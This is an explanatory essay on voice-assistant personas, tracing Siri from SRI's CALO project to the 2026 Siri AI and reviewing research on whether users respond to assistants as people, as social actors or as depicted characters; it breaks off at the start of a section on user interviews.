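# Voice assistants and personality: when users take a persona for a person

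## How Siri made talking to a computer ordinary

A voice assistant is software that takes spoken requests and answers in speech. Apple's Siri, released with the iPhone 4S in October 2011, was the first to find a mass audience, and Google, Microsoft and Amazon introduced their own assistants over the next few years. People use them to set timers, send messages, play music and look things up. Each one also presents a persona, a character with a name, a voice and a manner of speaking.

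People had been talking to computers for years by 2011. HuffPost's 2013 history of Siri, which draws on interviews with the founders, describes Wildfire, a 1994 telephone assistant whose sassy replies charmed its users but which few people adopted. Macintosh computers had accepted fixed spoken commands since the early 1990s. In *Secrets of Siri*, a history for the Computer History Museum, Weber writes that Siri differed in how conversational it felt, because it could handle some open-ended requests, such as finding a good place to eat nearby. Siri also came built into a phone that many people were going to buy anyway, which probably mattered as much.

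### From CALO to the iPhone

Siri grew out of military research. In 2003 DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, chose SRI International, a non-profit institute in California, to lead work on a software assistant that could learn on the job. SRI named it CALO, for Cognitive Assistant that Learns and Organizes. According to SRI's *Artificial intelligence*, the project ran for five years, cost $150 million and brought together more than 300 researchers from 22 institutions. HuffPost reports 500 people, but SRI's figure is safer to use because SRI ran the project.

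CALO was an assistant for the office computer. If a colleague dropped out of a meeting, it could work out from each person's role whether to cancel or reschedule, then send new invitations and find a room. It could also transcribe the meeting and list the resulting tasks. The instalment on CALO in SRI's *75 Years of Innovation* adds that researchers used it to try out speech and language processing.

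A second SRI project, Vanguard, was helping companies such as Motorola and Deutsche Telekom think about smartphones. In Xconomy's *The Story of Siri, from Birth at SRI to Acquisition by Apple* (2010), SRI's Bill Mark describes the Siri concept as a combination of the two projects that moved CALO's office assistant to the mobile phone, where online services were most awkward to use. Dag Kittlaus, a Motorola manager who had failed to win his employer's support for Vanguard's prototype, left for SRI in 2007. There he founded Siri Inc. with Tom Gruber and Adam Cheyer, the engineer who had been integrating CALO's parts. Their working name for the product was HAL, after the murderous computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*.

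According to SRI's *Siri*, the company raised $24 million in two rounds. The company released a free iPhone app in February 2010. Norman Winarsky, who sat on the board, told Xconomy that the team had expected to start with typed text only, but speech recognition software from outside firms became good enough, and the team surprised the board with a working demo. Users could talk to the app, but it replied in writing.

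Steve Jobs called Kittlaus three weeks after the launch, and Apple bought the company in April 2010. On October 4, 2011, Apple presented Siri as part of the iPhone 4S, now with a voice. Siri's persona had existed in writing for about twenty months before the public heard it speak.

### One request through the early Siri

*Intelligent UI*, on Tom Gruber's website, gives the example of a user who wants a table at a good Italian restaurant near work. The phone sent the audio of the request to a remote server, where speech recognition software turned it into text. The Siri team trained this software, which someone else had written, for the kinds of things people ask an assistant.

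Next the system had to work out what the user wanted. The usual method at the time was to identify the parts of speech in a sentence and build up its meaning from the grammar. Cheyer and his colleagues instead gave Siri a model of things in the world. In that model, a restaurant has a cuisine, a rating, an address and a price range, so Siri could match "Italian" to the cuisine and "near work" to the address. The model also helped Siri correct mishearings. In a noisy room, "closest coffee shop" can be misheard as "closest call Felicia", but Siri could recover the right phrase because "closest" usually goes with a place and people often ask assistants for places.

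The founders cared most about Siri's ability to use several web services at once. It could call on Yelp for reviews, a map service for distance and OpenTable for the booking, then merge their results into one answer or a finished transaction. The 2010 app could reach 42 services. Apple disconnected most of them, and iPhone users did not get restaurant booking back until 2012.

Finally, the system put together a reply, partly in words and partly as a list to scroll through, and from 2011 it also spoke. In Masters of Scale's *Hey Siri, who made you?*, Cheyer explains that engineers had a store of recordings of a voice actor, and for each sentence the software searched for the longest recorded stretch that fitted. If the actor had said "turn left", the software played the whole phrase. If she had only said "turn", it used that recording, assembled "left" from separate sounds, and smoothed the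 joins.

A transcript records the words of a request but not the tone, so a furious user and a cheerful one looked much the same from the second step on. Cheyer says that knowing a user's emotional state would have been useful, but that a system built around rigid requests to web services left little room for it. Siri already had trouble with the requests themselves. In a December 2012 test by the investment bank Piper Jaffray, it understood 91 percent of queries and answered 77 percent correctly. People familiar with the first app complained to HuffPost that Apple had made matters worse by hiding Siri's limits. The original had shown a screen of sample questions, while Apple's version left users to guess what it could do.

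### Who wrote the character and who voiced it

Brandeis University's *Serious About Siri* reports that Cheyer and his colleagues soon recognised that people liked the app because of its chatty personality. Kittlaus and a designer, Harry Saddler, wrote that personality much as novelists would, giving the assistant a backstory and an attitude. Kittlaus wanted it to be "otherworldly" and "vaguely aware of popular culture", with a "dry wit". They also wrote comebacks for the offbeat questions they expected. When asked about gyms, Siri replied, "Yeah, your grip feels weak", and when asked what had happened to HAL, it said it did not want to talk about it.

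Apple removed Siri's swearing but kept the practice of anticipating users' questions and writing jokes in reply. At the 2011 launch, an executive asked Siri who it was, and the press laughed when it answered, "I am a humble personal assistant." When users told Siri they loved it, it replied that all they needed was love and their iPhone. Amazon also wrote responses for Alexa in advance. In Harvard Gazette's *‘Siri, who provided your voice?’* (2019), the Alexa developer Noelle LaCharite recalls writing 800 lines of code to supply 600 daily affirmations.

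According to Gizmodo Australia, Winarsky told the Wall Street Journal in 2011 that the original team had many conversations about whether Siri should be gender-neutral and whether it should have an attitude. They settled on an occasional "light attitude". Apple wanted Siri to have more edge, though it kept the assistant "friendly and humble". Its guiding question was "how would we want a person to respond?"

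Siri's makers mostly presented it as female. The instalment on Siri in SRI's *75 Years of Innovation* says that Kittlaus picked the name because it was short, unusual and an obscure Scandinavian woman's name. American buyers of the iPhone 4S heard what Scientific American's *How Siri Makes Computers (and Coders) More Human* called "a calm female voice", though British buyers heard a man, Jon Briggs. Gendered Innovations' *Gendering Social Robots*, a Stanford resource on gender in design, describes the Siri character as "slightly sassy and demure", and notes that its programmers later made the replies to harassment less polite and more assertive.

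Siri's original American voice belonged to Susan Bennett. In The Hustle's *A Q+A with Susan Bennett, the original voice of Siri*, she describes recording for ScanSoft, a maker of automated telephone systems, four hours a day, five days a week, for the month of July 2005. She read sentences such as "Cow hoist in the tub hut today", chosen for their combinations of sounds, and had to keep the same pitch, tone and pace so that the pieces would fit together later. ScanSoft never told her what the recordings were for. She found out in October 2011, when a fellow actor emailed to say that the new iPhone sounded like her.

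AppleInsider's *Actress says credit for Siri's personality belongs to Apple programmers* sums up Bennett's view in its title, but she told The Hustle that her own acerbic humour had come through "a little", and that she was tired by the end of the recording sessions. The writers surely deserve most of the credit, since nobody can put much sarcasm into nonsense read at an even pitch. But some of the attitude did come from the sound of the voice. Bennett says that with the iPhone 5s, Apple used software to alter her recordings, and that the result had more of a smile in it and less snark.

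She also tells a secondhand story about another early Siri actor, who had been promoting himself as the voice. Someone at Apple called and asked him to stay anonymous so that users could imagine anyone they liked on the other end of the line. Gruber's website similarly describes Siri as the digital counterpart of a human assistant on the other end of a call.

The founders planned to develop the character further. They talked about personality "packs" that would make Siri's answers sweeter or sassier, and about having Siri pick up the user's way of speaking, so that a question in slang would get an answer in slang.

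### When models began to write the lines

A scripted persona has replies only for the questions its writers foresaw. Large language models, programs that learn from vast amounts of text to produce new text, removed that limit. They compose each reply, including any joke or kind word, when the request comes in. Weber dates the change to 2022, when ChatGPT and similar systems first made free-form conversation with a computer fluent.

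Designers still shape the character, but less directly, through training and standing instructions. Saleem (2026), in *Apple Reminds Siri AI That It's A Software*, reported that Apple tells the current Siri that it is software, with no emotions, body, gender, nationality or past of its own. In 2011, the writers would have prepared a denial like that as one more line, but a standing instruction has to cover whatever a user might ask.

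Cheyer thinks the new models can "create simulations of empathy", which his Siri never could. They have learned from their training how people talk as well as what they talk about. A sympathetic reply from the early Siri meant that a writer had expected people to bring up that kind of trouble. A language model can respond to the details of a user's particular trouble in words nobody has used before, so the user can't credit them to a writer.

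Computer speech also changed. Cheyer says software that joins recordings plays "look" and then "out", while newer models learn from many recordings that a person shouting "look out!" sounds nothing like a person saying hello. Some systems take in speech as well as produce it, and Moshi, a research system from 2024, does both in real time. Such a system can in principle react to how a user said something, because the tone isn't lost by converting the speech to text.

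### Siri AI

Apple announced a rebuilt assistant, Siri AI, on June 8, 2026, and released it with iOS 27 on September 14 (Engadget, *iOS 27 with Siri AI will be available on September 14*, 2026). Apple (2026) promised back-and-forth conversation, answers from the web, and help that draws on the user's messages, emails, photos and whatever is on the screen. A separate app keeps past conversations. When Siri AI drafts a message, it can match the punctuation and tone the user normally uses with that recipient, which comes close to the founders' old idea of a Siri that mimics people. Siri AI requires an iPhone 15 Pro or later. Apple launched it first in English and did not offer it in China or on iPhones and iPads in the European Union.

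The upgraded Siri uses a family of five models that Apple built with Google, two of them small enough to run on the device. Its character is still that of an assistant. Bonggolto (2026) reported in *Apple’s upgraded Siri is built for business, won't be your AI girlfriend* that Craig Federighi, Apple's software chief, dismissed the idea of Siri as an AI girlfriend or boyfriend.

Users can now also adjust Siri's voice with two sliders, one for pace and one for "expressivity", each with five levels. According to Engadget's *How to change Siri's voice*, moving the expressivity slider left makes the voice more robotic and neutral, and moving it right adds emotion, emphasis and inflection. A sample plays during the adjustment and changes as the slider moves (9to5Mac, 2026). At first only two new American voices had these controls, but in August 2026 Apple extended them to every American and British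 voice. *The new iOS 27 beta further expands Siri voice customization options* (Mayo, 2026) gives the total as eleven, and MacRumors' *Latest iOS 27 Beta Expands Siri AI Voice Customization* (2026) lists seven American and four British. MacRumors adds that the only iPhones that could run the feature at the time were the 17 Pro, the 17 Pro Max and the Air.

*Memory Efficient Audio Synthesis with Decoupled Temporal Depth Diffusion Transformers* (Hwang, Yadla and colleagues, 2026) describes how Apple makes this speech. A model on the phone produces a string of audio tokens, which are codes for short stretches of sound. A second program turns the codes into audio, taking about 10 milliseconds to make 160 milliseconds of sound. Apple trained that program on many hours of recorded voice assistant interactions, which are very different from the nonsense phrases Bennett recorded. On a five-point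 scale, Apple's listeners gave the new speech 4.15 on average, against 3.87 for the system it replaced. The gap was wider for conversational text, at 4.24 against 3.82. These scores measure how good the speech sounds, and a listener can give a voice full marks while being certain that it comes from a machine.

### One exchange and the words for it

In *iOS 27 Review*, Moren (2026) lists the faults that Siri AI shares with other language models, including misunderstandings and invented facts. He also describes an exchange that impressed him. While driving alone on a long trip, he asked Siri for an old episode about the American Revolution from a history podcast he did not subscribe to. After a moment, Siri said it had found one. He said, "Play that," and the episode started.

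The persona in this exchange is Siri, which consists of the name he used, the voice in the car, and the polite, brief manner of the reply. Apple can change everything behind a persona and still keep the persona, as it did in 2026 when it replaced the software and kept the name. A person, such as Moren or Susan Bennett, has thoughts, feelings and a continuing identity. Siri's persona can appear to have all of these, but under the instruction Saleem reported, the model must disclaim several of them.

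Personality means the stable traits, such as extraversion, that people ascribe to a speaker. If Siri sounded brisk on that drive and on the next ten, Moren might come to think of it as brisk by nature. Agency means the capacity to intend, decide and act, which users also ascribe to a speaker. Moren ascribes a little agency to Siri when he writes that it "came back to report" what it had found, as one would say of a colleague sent to look for a file.

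Anthropomorphism is the habit of ascribing human traits, thoughts or feelings to something that is not human. In its history of Siri, SRI notes that people do this with dogs and cars. SRI doesn't settle on one pronoun for Siri either, referring to "her/him/its dulcet tones".

Paralinguistic cues are the pitch, pace, loudness, intonation and pauses that accompany spoken words. Moren could have said "Play that" eagerly or wearily, and Siri could have answered in a flat or delighted voice. Apple's sliders let the user choose between those two voices without changing Siri's words. Listeners readily infer a speaker's traits from such cues.

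None of these terms settles what Moren took Siri to be when he used it in the car. People say that a printer refuses to print without meaning that it has made up its mind, so a phrase like "came back to report" is weak evidence of what he believed. He may have been working a machine by voice, or going along with a character that he knew Apple had designed. Or he may have treated Siri, for those few seconds, much as he would have treated a passenger. If Bennett's story is right, Apple was content to let people imagine whoever they liked.

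## The view that people respond to a talking machine as they do to a person

In the 1990s, Clifford Nass and Byron Reeves, communication researchers at Stanford University, argued that people automatically apply to computers the social rules they use with each other. They thought nearly everyone does this with almost any machine, and that very few human-like cues are enough to trigger it. If Moren treated Siri much like a passenger, that would fit their view, which researchers call "computers are social actors". Behaviour of this kind, such as politeness to a machine, is called a social response.

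*The Media Equation* (Reeves and Nass, 1996) draws on thirty-five studies and describes a simple method for designing them. Reeves and Nass took a published finding about how people treat each other, replaced the word "person" with "computer" or "picture", and ran the experiment again. Many of the machines were very plain, and a response to bare text on a screen can't be due to a charming character like the one Siri's writers later created.

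### The politeness experiment

People judge someone's performance more kindly when that person is the one asking. A mayor who asks a voter "How am I doing?" will hear a better answer than a pollster who asks the same voter about the mayor. Nass, Steuer and Tauber reported in 1994 that people show computers the same courtesy.

In the version of the experiment that Reeves and Nass describe, twenty-two people sat down one at a time at a black computer whose screen showed only text and buttons. They read twenty facts about Americans, such as the share of teenagers who kiss on a first date, and indicated after each one how much they already knew about it. They thought their answers affected what came next, but everyone got the same facts in the same order. They then took a test, which the program marked before displaying praise for the computer's teaching. Afterward, each participant judged how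 well twenty-two adjectives, including "competent" and "friendly", described the session. Half did this on the computer that had taught them, and half on another one across the room.

The people who stayed at the same computer gave more positive ratings on twenty of the twenty-two adjectives. Their ratings also varied less from person to person, as one would expect if some were holding back criticism. The researchers found the same pattern when they replaced the second computer with a paper questionnaire, and when the lesson came through a loudspeaker in a human voice.

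Afterwards the researchers explained their prediction to the participants, who all said that they had not changed their ratings to be polite to a computer and never would. The participants were experienced users. All of them used computers daily, and many wrote programs.

One objection was that the participants were being polite to whoever had written the software. Reeves and Nass had a good answer. The people who used two computers assumed that a single programmer was responsible for both, so politeness toward that programmer should have raised the ratings on both machines.

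The researchers were less convincing when they rejected the possibility that participants were knowingly playing along, on the grounds that nobody mentioned pretending. They also warned that people cannot reliably report how they respond to media, so they can hardly trust what participants said about pretending while distrusting what they said about politeness. Students who denied having been polite to a machine may also simply have been embarrassed.

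### The gendered-voice experiment

Nass, Moon and Green (1997) had forty people use talking computers whose only sign of gender was the voice. The participants took lessons on computers and technology, a stereotypically male topic, and on love and relationships, a stereotypically female one. Some heard the lessons in a recorded man's voice and others in a recorded woman's. A second computer then played a recording that praised the lessons in a different voice, again male or female.

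Participants showed all three of the gender stereotypes tested. For example, they found praise more convincing in a male voice. They also found the female-voiced tutor more informative about love and relationships than the male-voiced one, and less informative about technology. In the debriefing, every participant said that the male-voiced and female-voiced computers were no different and that stereotyping a computer would be ludicrous.

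Nass and colleagues did not deceive anyone about where the voices came from, and they took this as a sign of how powerful the tendency is. But the voices were recordings of real people, so a listener could apply a stereotype to a recorded woman without treating the computer as a person. Nass's group later narrowed this gap in the argument by using unmistakably synthetic voices that differed in pitch. People still followed the male-sounding voice's advice more often. Nass and Lee later showed that listeners also hear personality in synthetic speech.

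In *Can Computer Personalities Be Human Personalities?*, Nass, Moon and colleagues (1995) used a minimal set of cues, without a voice, to create dominant and submissive computers. The 48 participants responded to these computers as they would have to people with similar personalities.

More recent work on gender mostly agrees. According to the Stanford Graduate School of Business, Ashley Martin found that people describe male and female voice assistants in completely different terms, and credit the male ones with having "got things done". Bazazi, Karpus and Yasseri (2025) reported that the gender assigned to an AI agent affects how people interact with it. But Mooshammer and Etzrodt (2022), in *Gender Ambiguity in Voice Based Assistants*, cite research in which some listeners regarded female-voiced assistants as neutral or as something else. After a decade of Siri and Alexa, people may have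 started to hear assistants as a category of their own.

### Mindlessness, and why speech might matter most

Reeves and Nass attributed their results to evolution. For nearly all of human history, anything that acted socially was a person, so a brain that automatically treated it as one was rarely wrong. People can override this response, but doing so takes effort and they soon stop. Reeves and Nass's favourite example comes from a US congressional hearing on television violence, where the entertainer Shari Lewis appeared with her hand puppet, Lamb Chop. After the puppet had "spoken", a senator asked Lewis whether she agreed with Lamb Chop. Reportedly, none of the senators laughed right away.

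In 2000, Nass and Moon explained the mechanism in more detail as mindlessness, a term they took from the psychologist Ellen Langer. Someone who acts mindlessly notices a few familiar cues, applies the rule that usually goes with them, and overlooks everything else, including clear evidence that the rule doesn't fit. In the politeness experiment, a request to rate the lesson appeared on the computer that had given it. This is similar enough to a teacher asking about their own lesson that users answer politely before considering whether a computer can be offended.

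Nass and Moon also used mindlessness to explain a study in which people thought a "specialist" television set provided better content than a "generalist" one. Presumably none of them took the set for a person. They had accepted a label without thinking, so mindlessness covers some mistakes that have little to do with treating machines as people.

Evolution and mindlessness lead to different predictions, though defenders of the view often treat them as one explanation. An evolved response should be about as strong today as it was in 1994, whereas a habit that people learned from dealing with each other could weaken, or be replaced by a new one, after years of using machines that talk.

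Nass and Brave argued in *Wired for Speech* (2005) that all speech, human or machine, sets off automatic responses. The evolutionary reasoning is most plausible for speech. Until recently only people could speak, so listeners gained nothing by wondering whether a voice belonged to a person and did better to work out immediately who was speaking and what they wanted. In *what lies ahead?*, an essay for the broadcaster PBS, Nass adds that listeners rapidly sort voices by gender, personality, emotion and place of origin, and use the result to decide whom to like and trust. He counted more than fifty studies in which people applied the same shortcuts to voice technology.

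Nass's group also tested whether people respond to the voice or to the computer it comes from. Participants took a spoken lesson and then heard a spoken evaluation that praised the tutor. They thought better of the tutor if the praise came in a different voice, much as people trust praise from others more than self-praise. It made no difference whether the praise came from the same computer or another one. *Anthropomorphism, Agency, & Ethopoeia* (1993) had already reported that people treat different voices as distinct agents. This is probably the most useful of the old results for understanding assistants. Siri has the same voice on a phone and in a car, so if social responses follow the voice, users are responding to the persona rather than the device.

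The politeness experiment gives speech no such special place, since voices there made people no more polite than text had.

### Behaving socially without believing that anyone is there

The "computers are social actors" view is only that people behave socially towards machines. This is separate from the claim that people think someone is there, since a person can thank Siri without believing that there is anyone to thank.

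Nass (1992) wrote in *Computers Are Social Actors*, the announcement of a talk, that even people who know computers well "exhibit anthropomorphism". By 1996 he and Reeves had rejected the term. They defined anthropomorphism as the mistaken belief that an object is human, and held that this belief is rare and does not explain their results. People respond socially even when they know that it is inappropriate.

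The book doesn't always stick to this. Reeves and Nass also write that "it is belief, not disbelief, that is automatic", and that people accept media as real people until something reminds them otherwise. Taken literally, those sentences make the second claim, that people take the machine for a person, and the experiments don't support it. The experiments measured ratings and judgments, not whether a participant had, even for a moment, taken the computer to be somebody, and it is hard to see how an experiment could measure that.

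Surveys give some idea of what people believe about voice assistants when they stop to think. In *Voice-Based Agents as Personified Things*, Etzrodt and Engesser (2021) asked 853 people, and then another 435, to classify Alexa or the Google Assistant on a scale from thing to person. Most chose neither end, classifying the assistant as a thing with some of the attributes of a person. Someone who gives this answer may still be very polite to the assistant, just as a user who insists that Siri is only software may still apologise to it.

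### Heyselaar's attempt to repeat the result

For almost thirty years nobody repeated the politeness experiment as Nass and his colleagues had run it, though many people ran variations on it. Heyselaar (2023), in *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers*, repeated the original at Radboud University in the Netherlands with 132 participants, with an average age of about 23. ("CASA" stands for "computers are social actors".) She worked from the original scripts and kept the lesson, the test and the computer's praise for its own teaching. As in the original, there were no pictures or voices, and the text used "this computer" instead of "I". The second computer was in the next room.

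By her account, the original study had ten students in each group. Those who stayed at the same computer gave an average rating of 5.6 on a ten-point index, and those who moved gave 4.5. In her own study both groups averaged 5.7, and the spread of ratings did not differ between them.

The original gap is about one and a half standard deviations, which is very large for a change as small as moving to another computer. Experiments with ten people per group often produce overestimates of that kind. Heyselaar's sample was large enough to give her a good chance of detecting a gap a third that size. Her figures imply that the true difference could be up to about a third of a standard deviation. A small politeness effect may therefore still exist, but today's students are very unlikely to respond to a plain desktop computer as strongly as the 1994 results suggested.

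People now expect devices to be connected, so Heyselaar raises the possibility that her participants assumed the first computer would have access to ratings given on the second, and were polite on both. The averages fit this reading quite well. Ratings on the same computer hardly changed between the two studies, while ratings on the different computer rose by 1.2 points to about the same level. But this comparison is weak evidence, because it is between Stanford students in the 1990s and Dutch students in 2022, who may just have enjoyed the lesson more.

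Some independent evidence supports the idea that networks change whom people think they are dealing with. According to the encyclopedia article *Computers are social actors*, Hong and Sundar found in 2011 that people using cloud services judged the service provider on the internet rather than the machine in front of them. Siri's users have even more reason to do so, because the same assistant, from the same company, answers on all their devices. It is therefore not obvious which device could serve as a neutral one for asking users what they think of the assistant.

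### Whether the effect wears off

Heyselaar attributes the effect to the novelty of the technology. The participants in the early 1990s used computers mainly for email and word processing, so a machine that taught them, marked their answers and displayed praise for its own performance was new to them. She cites research in which children at first learned more from a robot tutor than from ordinary teaching, but lost much of that advantage after three weeks. In another study, people talked to a chatbot repeatedly over three weeks and found it less likable each time. If she is right, users' social responses to Siri and Alexa should also fade, perhaps within a generation.

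The evidence on fading is good, but it concerns learning and liking more than politeness. Her other argument, that past experiments succeeded with new devices and failed with familiar ones, depends heavily on which devices count as new. She counts Alexa and a lost robot in 2016 as new, and a text chatbot in 2003 as old. Her list of successes also includes a 2018 experiment by Carolus and colleagues on politeness to smartphones, eleven years after the first iPhone. Etzrodt and Engesser found that people who had used an assistant regularly saw it as more like a person, which is the opposite of what the novelty proposal suggests. That could be because people who see it that way use it more.

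The failures extend beyond old desktop computers. FORRT's *Are People Polite to Computers?*, an entry in an online record of repeated experiments, lists a 2020 study by Leichtmann and Nitsch that looked for the politeness effect with robots, but the data did not support their hypotheses.

Defenders of this view can cite *Voice Assistants are Social Actors* (Schneider, 2022), which reports four experiments in Germany with smart speakers (loudspeakers with a built-in assistant) and 407 participants in all. In the first, people rated the assistant more favourably when they gave their ratings on the device itself than when they used a separate computer. In others, they were more helpful to a speaker after the experiment had made them its teammates, and did more optional tasks for one that had helped them earlier. They also applied gender stereotypes to the speaker's voice, which affected how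 readily they complied with it.

These results make it hard to argue that social responses have disappeared. The politeness result is the least secure, because people answer a smart speaker aloud and a computer by hand, and they may give kinder ratings aloud, whoever is asking. Heyselaar left out the original study's paper questionnaire because of a similar concern.

Two years before Heyselaar's study, Lombard and Xu, in *Social Responses to Media Technologies in the 21st Century*, proposed a wider version of the view, "media are social actors", which distinguishes primary from secondary social cues. They accept that some responses are mindless and others considered. On this version, people could stop responding socially to a plain desktop computer but still respond that way to a speaking assistant. That is a reasonable reply, but it gives up much of Reeves and Nass's claim that even "rather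 pathetic" imitations of life were enough to draw social responses from everybody.

The University of Florida's *The Psychological Mechanisms Behind Users’ Social Response to Emerging Technologies* reports more direct support for mindlessness. Researchers presented people with technologies ranging from books and televisions to smartwatches and smart speakers, and found that mindlessness explained more of people's social responses than deliberate thought did. The pattern was similar for old and new devices, which the researchers took as a sign that the tendency is rooted in evolution. It could equally come from habits that people learn early and apply everywhere.

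### Results with newer systems

Language models differ from the machines in all these experiments. *The User-In-Context Framework* (2026) accepts that people's basic response to interactive technology can be social, but notes that the original studies typically used a single session with a computer that followed fixed rules and kept no memory of the user. Today's chatbots adapt to their users over many conversations. A result from 1994 or 2022 about a quiz program may therefore be a poor guide to how people respond to Siri AI, whether or not it supports this view.

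Recent studies mostly test related questions instead of repeating the politeness experiment. *Evolving chatbots, shifted perceptions* revisits a 2019 experiment on chatbots that write in a warm, conversational style. The style again gave users a stronger sense of social presence, the feeling of dealing with someone. But only some of the original findings were replicated, and the effects were generally smaller. Heyselaar would expect this, although effects often shrink in repeat experiments even if nothing in the world has changed.

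Other studies compare a machine with a human directly, which the 1994 design did not. In *Applying social cognition to feedback chatbots*, people judged polite or blunt feedback from either a chatbot or a teacher. They thought a polite feedback giver was more benevolent than a blunt one, and a chatbot less benevolent than a teacher. Similarly, Aharoni and Fridlund (2006) found that participants made more effort to engage or appease an interviewer when they believed it was human. People seem to apply many of the same social rules to machines, but less strongly. These results don't fit the book's stronger claim that media equal real life.

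In 2025, Elise Duffau and her colleagues found that people's perception of politeness depended partly on the activity, such as a game or a lesson, and partly on whether they believed they were communicating with a person or an artificial agent (UC Santa Cruz, *Ph.D. candidate Elise Duffau co-authors article on voice assistant politeness*). If people's response to a talking machine were wholly automatic, that belief should have mattered much less.

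Nass's participants in the 1990s insisted that they would never be polite to a computer, but many people now say they try to be. In a Barna Group survey of Americans who use generative AI at least monthly, reported in Speech Technology, three in four Millennials and members of Generation X said they try to be polite when they ask a question or give a prompt, as did 65 percent of Boomers. People who decide to say "please" to Alexa are not acting mindlessly. They may be keeping up a good habit, hoping for a better answer, or enjoying a conversation with a character they know somebody wrote.

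## The view that people treat the persona as a character, not a person

People don't have to believe a fictional character is real to enjoy talking with it. An adult who chats with a child's hand puppet answers its questions and laughs at its jokes without thinking it is alive. Herbert Clark, a psychologist at Stanford, and Kerstin Fischer, who studies language and technology at the University of Southern Denmark, think people treat talking machines the same way. Their 2023 paper, *Social robots as depictions of social agents*, is mainly about robots with bodies, but it groups Siri, Alexa and the Google Assistant with ventriloquists' dummies and the actress who plays Snow White at Disneyland.

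Clark and Fischer started from the seemingly irrational way people treat a robot as both a companion and a machine. Owners of Aibo, Sony's robot dog, wrote on an online forum that it cheered them up, and one counted it as part of the family. Yet three quarters of the postings also contained words such as "toy", "battery" or "computer". People do much the same at the cinema. In one experiment that Clark and Fischer cite, 150 undergraduate women watched five minutes of *Steel Magnolias*, in which a mother talks to her friends about her daughter's death. About a fifth cried, though presumably none thought that the actress, Sally Field, had lost a child.

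The best argument for this view is that people have spent thousands of hours with films, dolls and puppets before they meet an assistant, so they need no special instinct for machines. They can cry over a character they know is invented, so a kind word to Alexa, or even real affection for it, does not show that they have mistaken it for a person.

The view also explains some behaviour that is hard to reconcile with Reeves and Nass's idea that people follow the rules of politeness automatically with machines. A robot called Smooth offered water, in English, to three Danish adults. One of them, whom Clark and Fischer call Beth, took a glass, and when the robot said "Cheers!" she raised the glass and said "Cheers" back. Then she laughed and immediately began talking to her friends in Danish, which would have been very rude in front of an English-speaking guest.

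### The device, the depiction and the character

Clark and Fischer illustrate their account with Michelangelo's *David*. A viewer can truthfully say that it is Carrara marble, that it is a statue of David, or that it is David getting ready to fight Goliath. The first statement is about the physical object, which they call the base scene. The second is about the depiction proper, which is the features of the marble that Michelangelo intended people to see as a man, plus anything that tells them how to interpret it, such as a label. The third is about the scene depicted, which viewers have to imagine.

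Viewers of a statue also know which features to ignore. They don't conclude from a five-metre marble figure of David that he was bigger than Goliath, and they don't treat pigeon droppings on it as part of his story.

Moren's request for a podcast in the car has the same three parts. The base was the phone, the car's loudspeakers and Apple's servers, which together produced sound. The depiction was the name Siri and the sound, which Apple had shaped to resemble a helpful person talking. The short wait before the answer came from the base, and Moren had no reason to hear it as hesitation. The character was an assistant called Siri, who looked for the episode and found it. If Moren had said "Thanks, Siri" when the episode started, he would have been thanking the character.

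Moren could do so while knowing that Siri is an Apple product, because people follow a depiction on two levels. They engage with the imagined events and also appreciate how somebody is producing them. When Hamlet stabs Polonius, the audience is horrified, but nobody calls an ambulance for the actor. If Siri had played the wrong episode, Moren might have grumbled at Siri, but he would have blamed Apple in his review. Clark and Fischer compare this to a bakery, where a customer may be angry with a rude server but holds the bakery responsible.

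People watching Hamlet imagine themselves in Denmark, whereas people watching a puppet or using an assistant like Siri imagine the character here and now. This difference is important because a character who is "here" can do real things. Clark and Fischer give the example of a robot that kicks a real ball to a real person. Similarly, Siri's search for the podcast may be partly make-believe, but Moren did get to hear the podcast.

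### People who don't play along

Not everyone plays along with a persona. In one of Fischer's studies, participants guided Aibo along a route by telling it where to go. Aibo first said hello and asked how they were. One participant said she was good, asked Aibo the same question, and laughed. Another waited two seconds and said, "Go straight." Fischer calls people who respond like the first participant players, and people who respond like the second non-players.

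The share of people who play along varies widely. In a laboratory study, 97 percent of children and teenagers returned a robot's greeting and its offer of a handshake. In the lobby of a Danish concert hall, 78 percent of people returned the greeting of a robot called Smooth. In another laboratory study, only 40 percent greeted a talking wheelchair. At a university reception desk with a robot that took typed questions, about half of the visitors began with a greeting. Those visitors were more likely to be polite and make small talk, while the others used the robot like an information kiosk.

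Clark and Fischer conclude that social responses can't be automatic, because people differ in their willingness to respond. These figures count against Reeves and Nass's claim about *all* people. They are weaker evidence for pretence, since Reeves and Nass allowed that people can override an automatic response, and the visitors who skipped the greeting may have been in a hurry. The participant's laugh is stronger evidence for pretence. People don't usually laugh when they ask a colleague how she is, so the participant was probably self-conscious about the game.

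### The Kents try to start a quiz

*Voice Interfaces in Everyday Life* (2018), by Porcheron, Joel Fischer and colleagues, provides the most detailed record of how people talk to an assistant at home. They gave an Amazon Echo, a smart speaker with Alexa, to three couples and two families with children for a month. Whenever a separate recorder next to the Echo detected the word "Alexa", it saved the previous minute of sound and at least the next minute. This produced over six hours of audio with 883 requests.

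The published extracts record one family, whom the researchers call the Kents, at dinner on Mother's Day. They had owned the Echo for about a week and wanted to play a music quiz. Carl, the father, asked for it and got five seconds of silence. His daughter Emma, who was about ten, said that "she" didn't like that, and tried a slightly different command. Alexa offered her a radio station. Susan, the mother, tried next and got more silence, and Emma repeated her remark.

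Later they asked for a "family quiz". After Susan and Emma had both failed, Emma's brother Liam repeated the request with "please". Emma and Carl laughed, and the request failed again. Carl shortened it to "family quiz", then finally got a useful response with "enable family quiz".

Porcheron and colleagues concluded that families talk *around* the device but do not treat it as a partner in the conversation. When a reply made no sense, the families treated it as faulty output and tried to fix it. The depiction account fits this well. Emma attributed a silence to the character's feelings, but she responded by changing the command rather than apologising to Alexa or asking what was wrong. Liam's "please" doesn't look like automatic courtesy either, because he said it only on the third attempt and his family found it funny.

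The recordings fit nearly as well with a simpler reading, in which the Kents were just operating a machine and "she didn't like that" was only a figure of speech. Porcheron and colleagues can't determine which reading is right, because they studied how talk is organised, not what people believed. They also decided in advance not to analyse the Echo as a participant in the conversation, so their conclusion partly reflects their method.

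### Bad assistants and phantom friends

Interviews give a better idea of what users had in mind. For *Like Having a Really Bad PA* (2016), Luger and Sellen interviewed fourteen regular users of voice assistants by phone or Skype, nine men and five women aged 25 to 60. Ten used Siri, five used Google Now, an earlier Google assistant, and one used Microsoft's Cortana; some used more than one.

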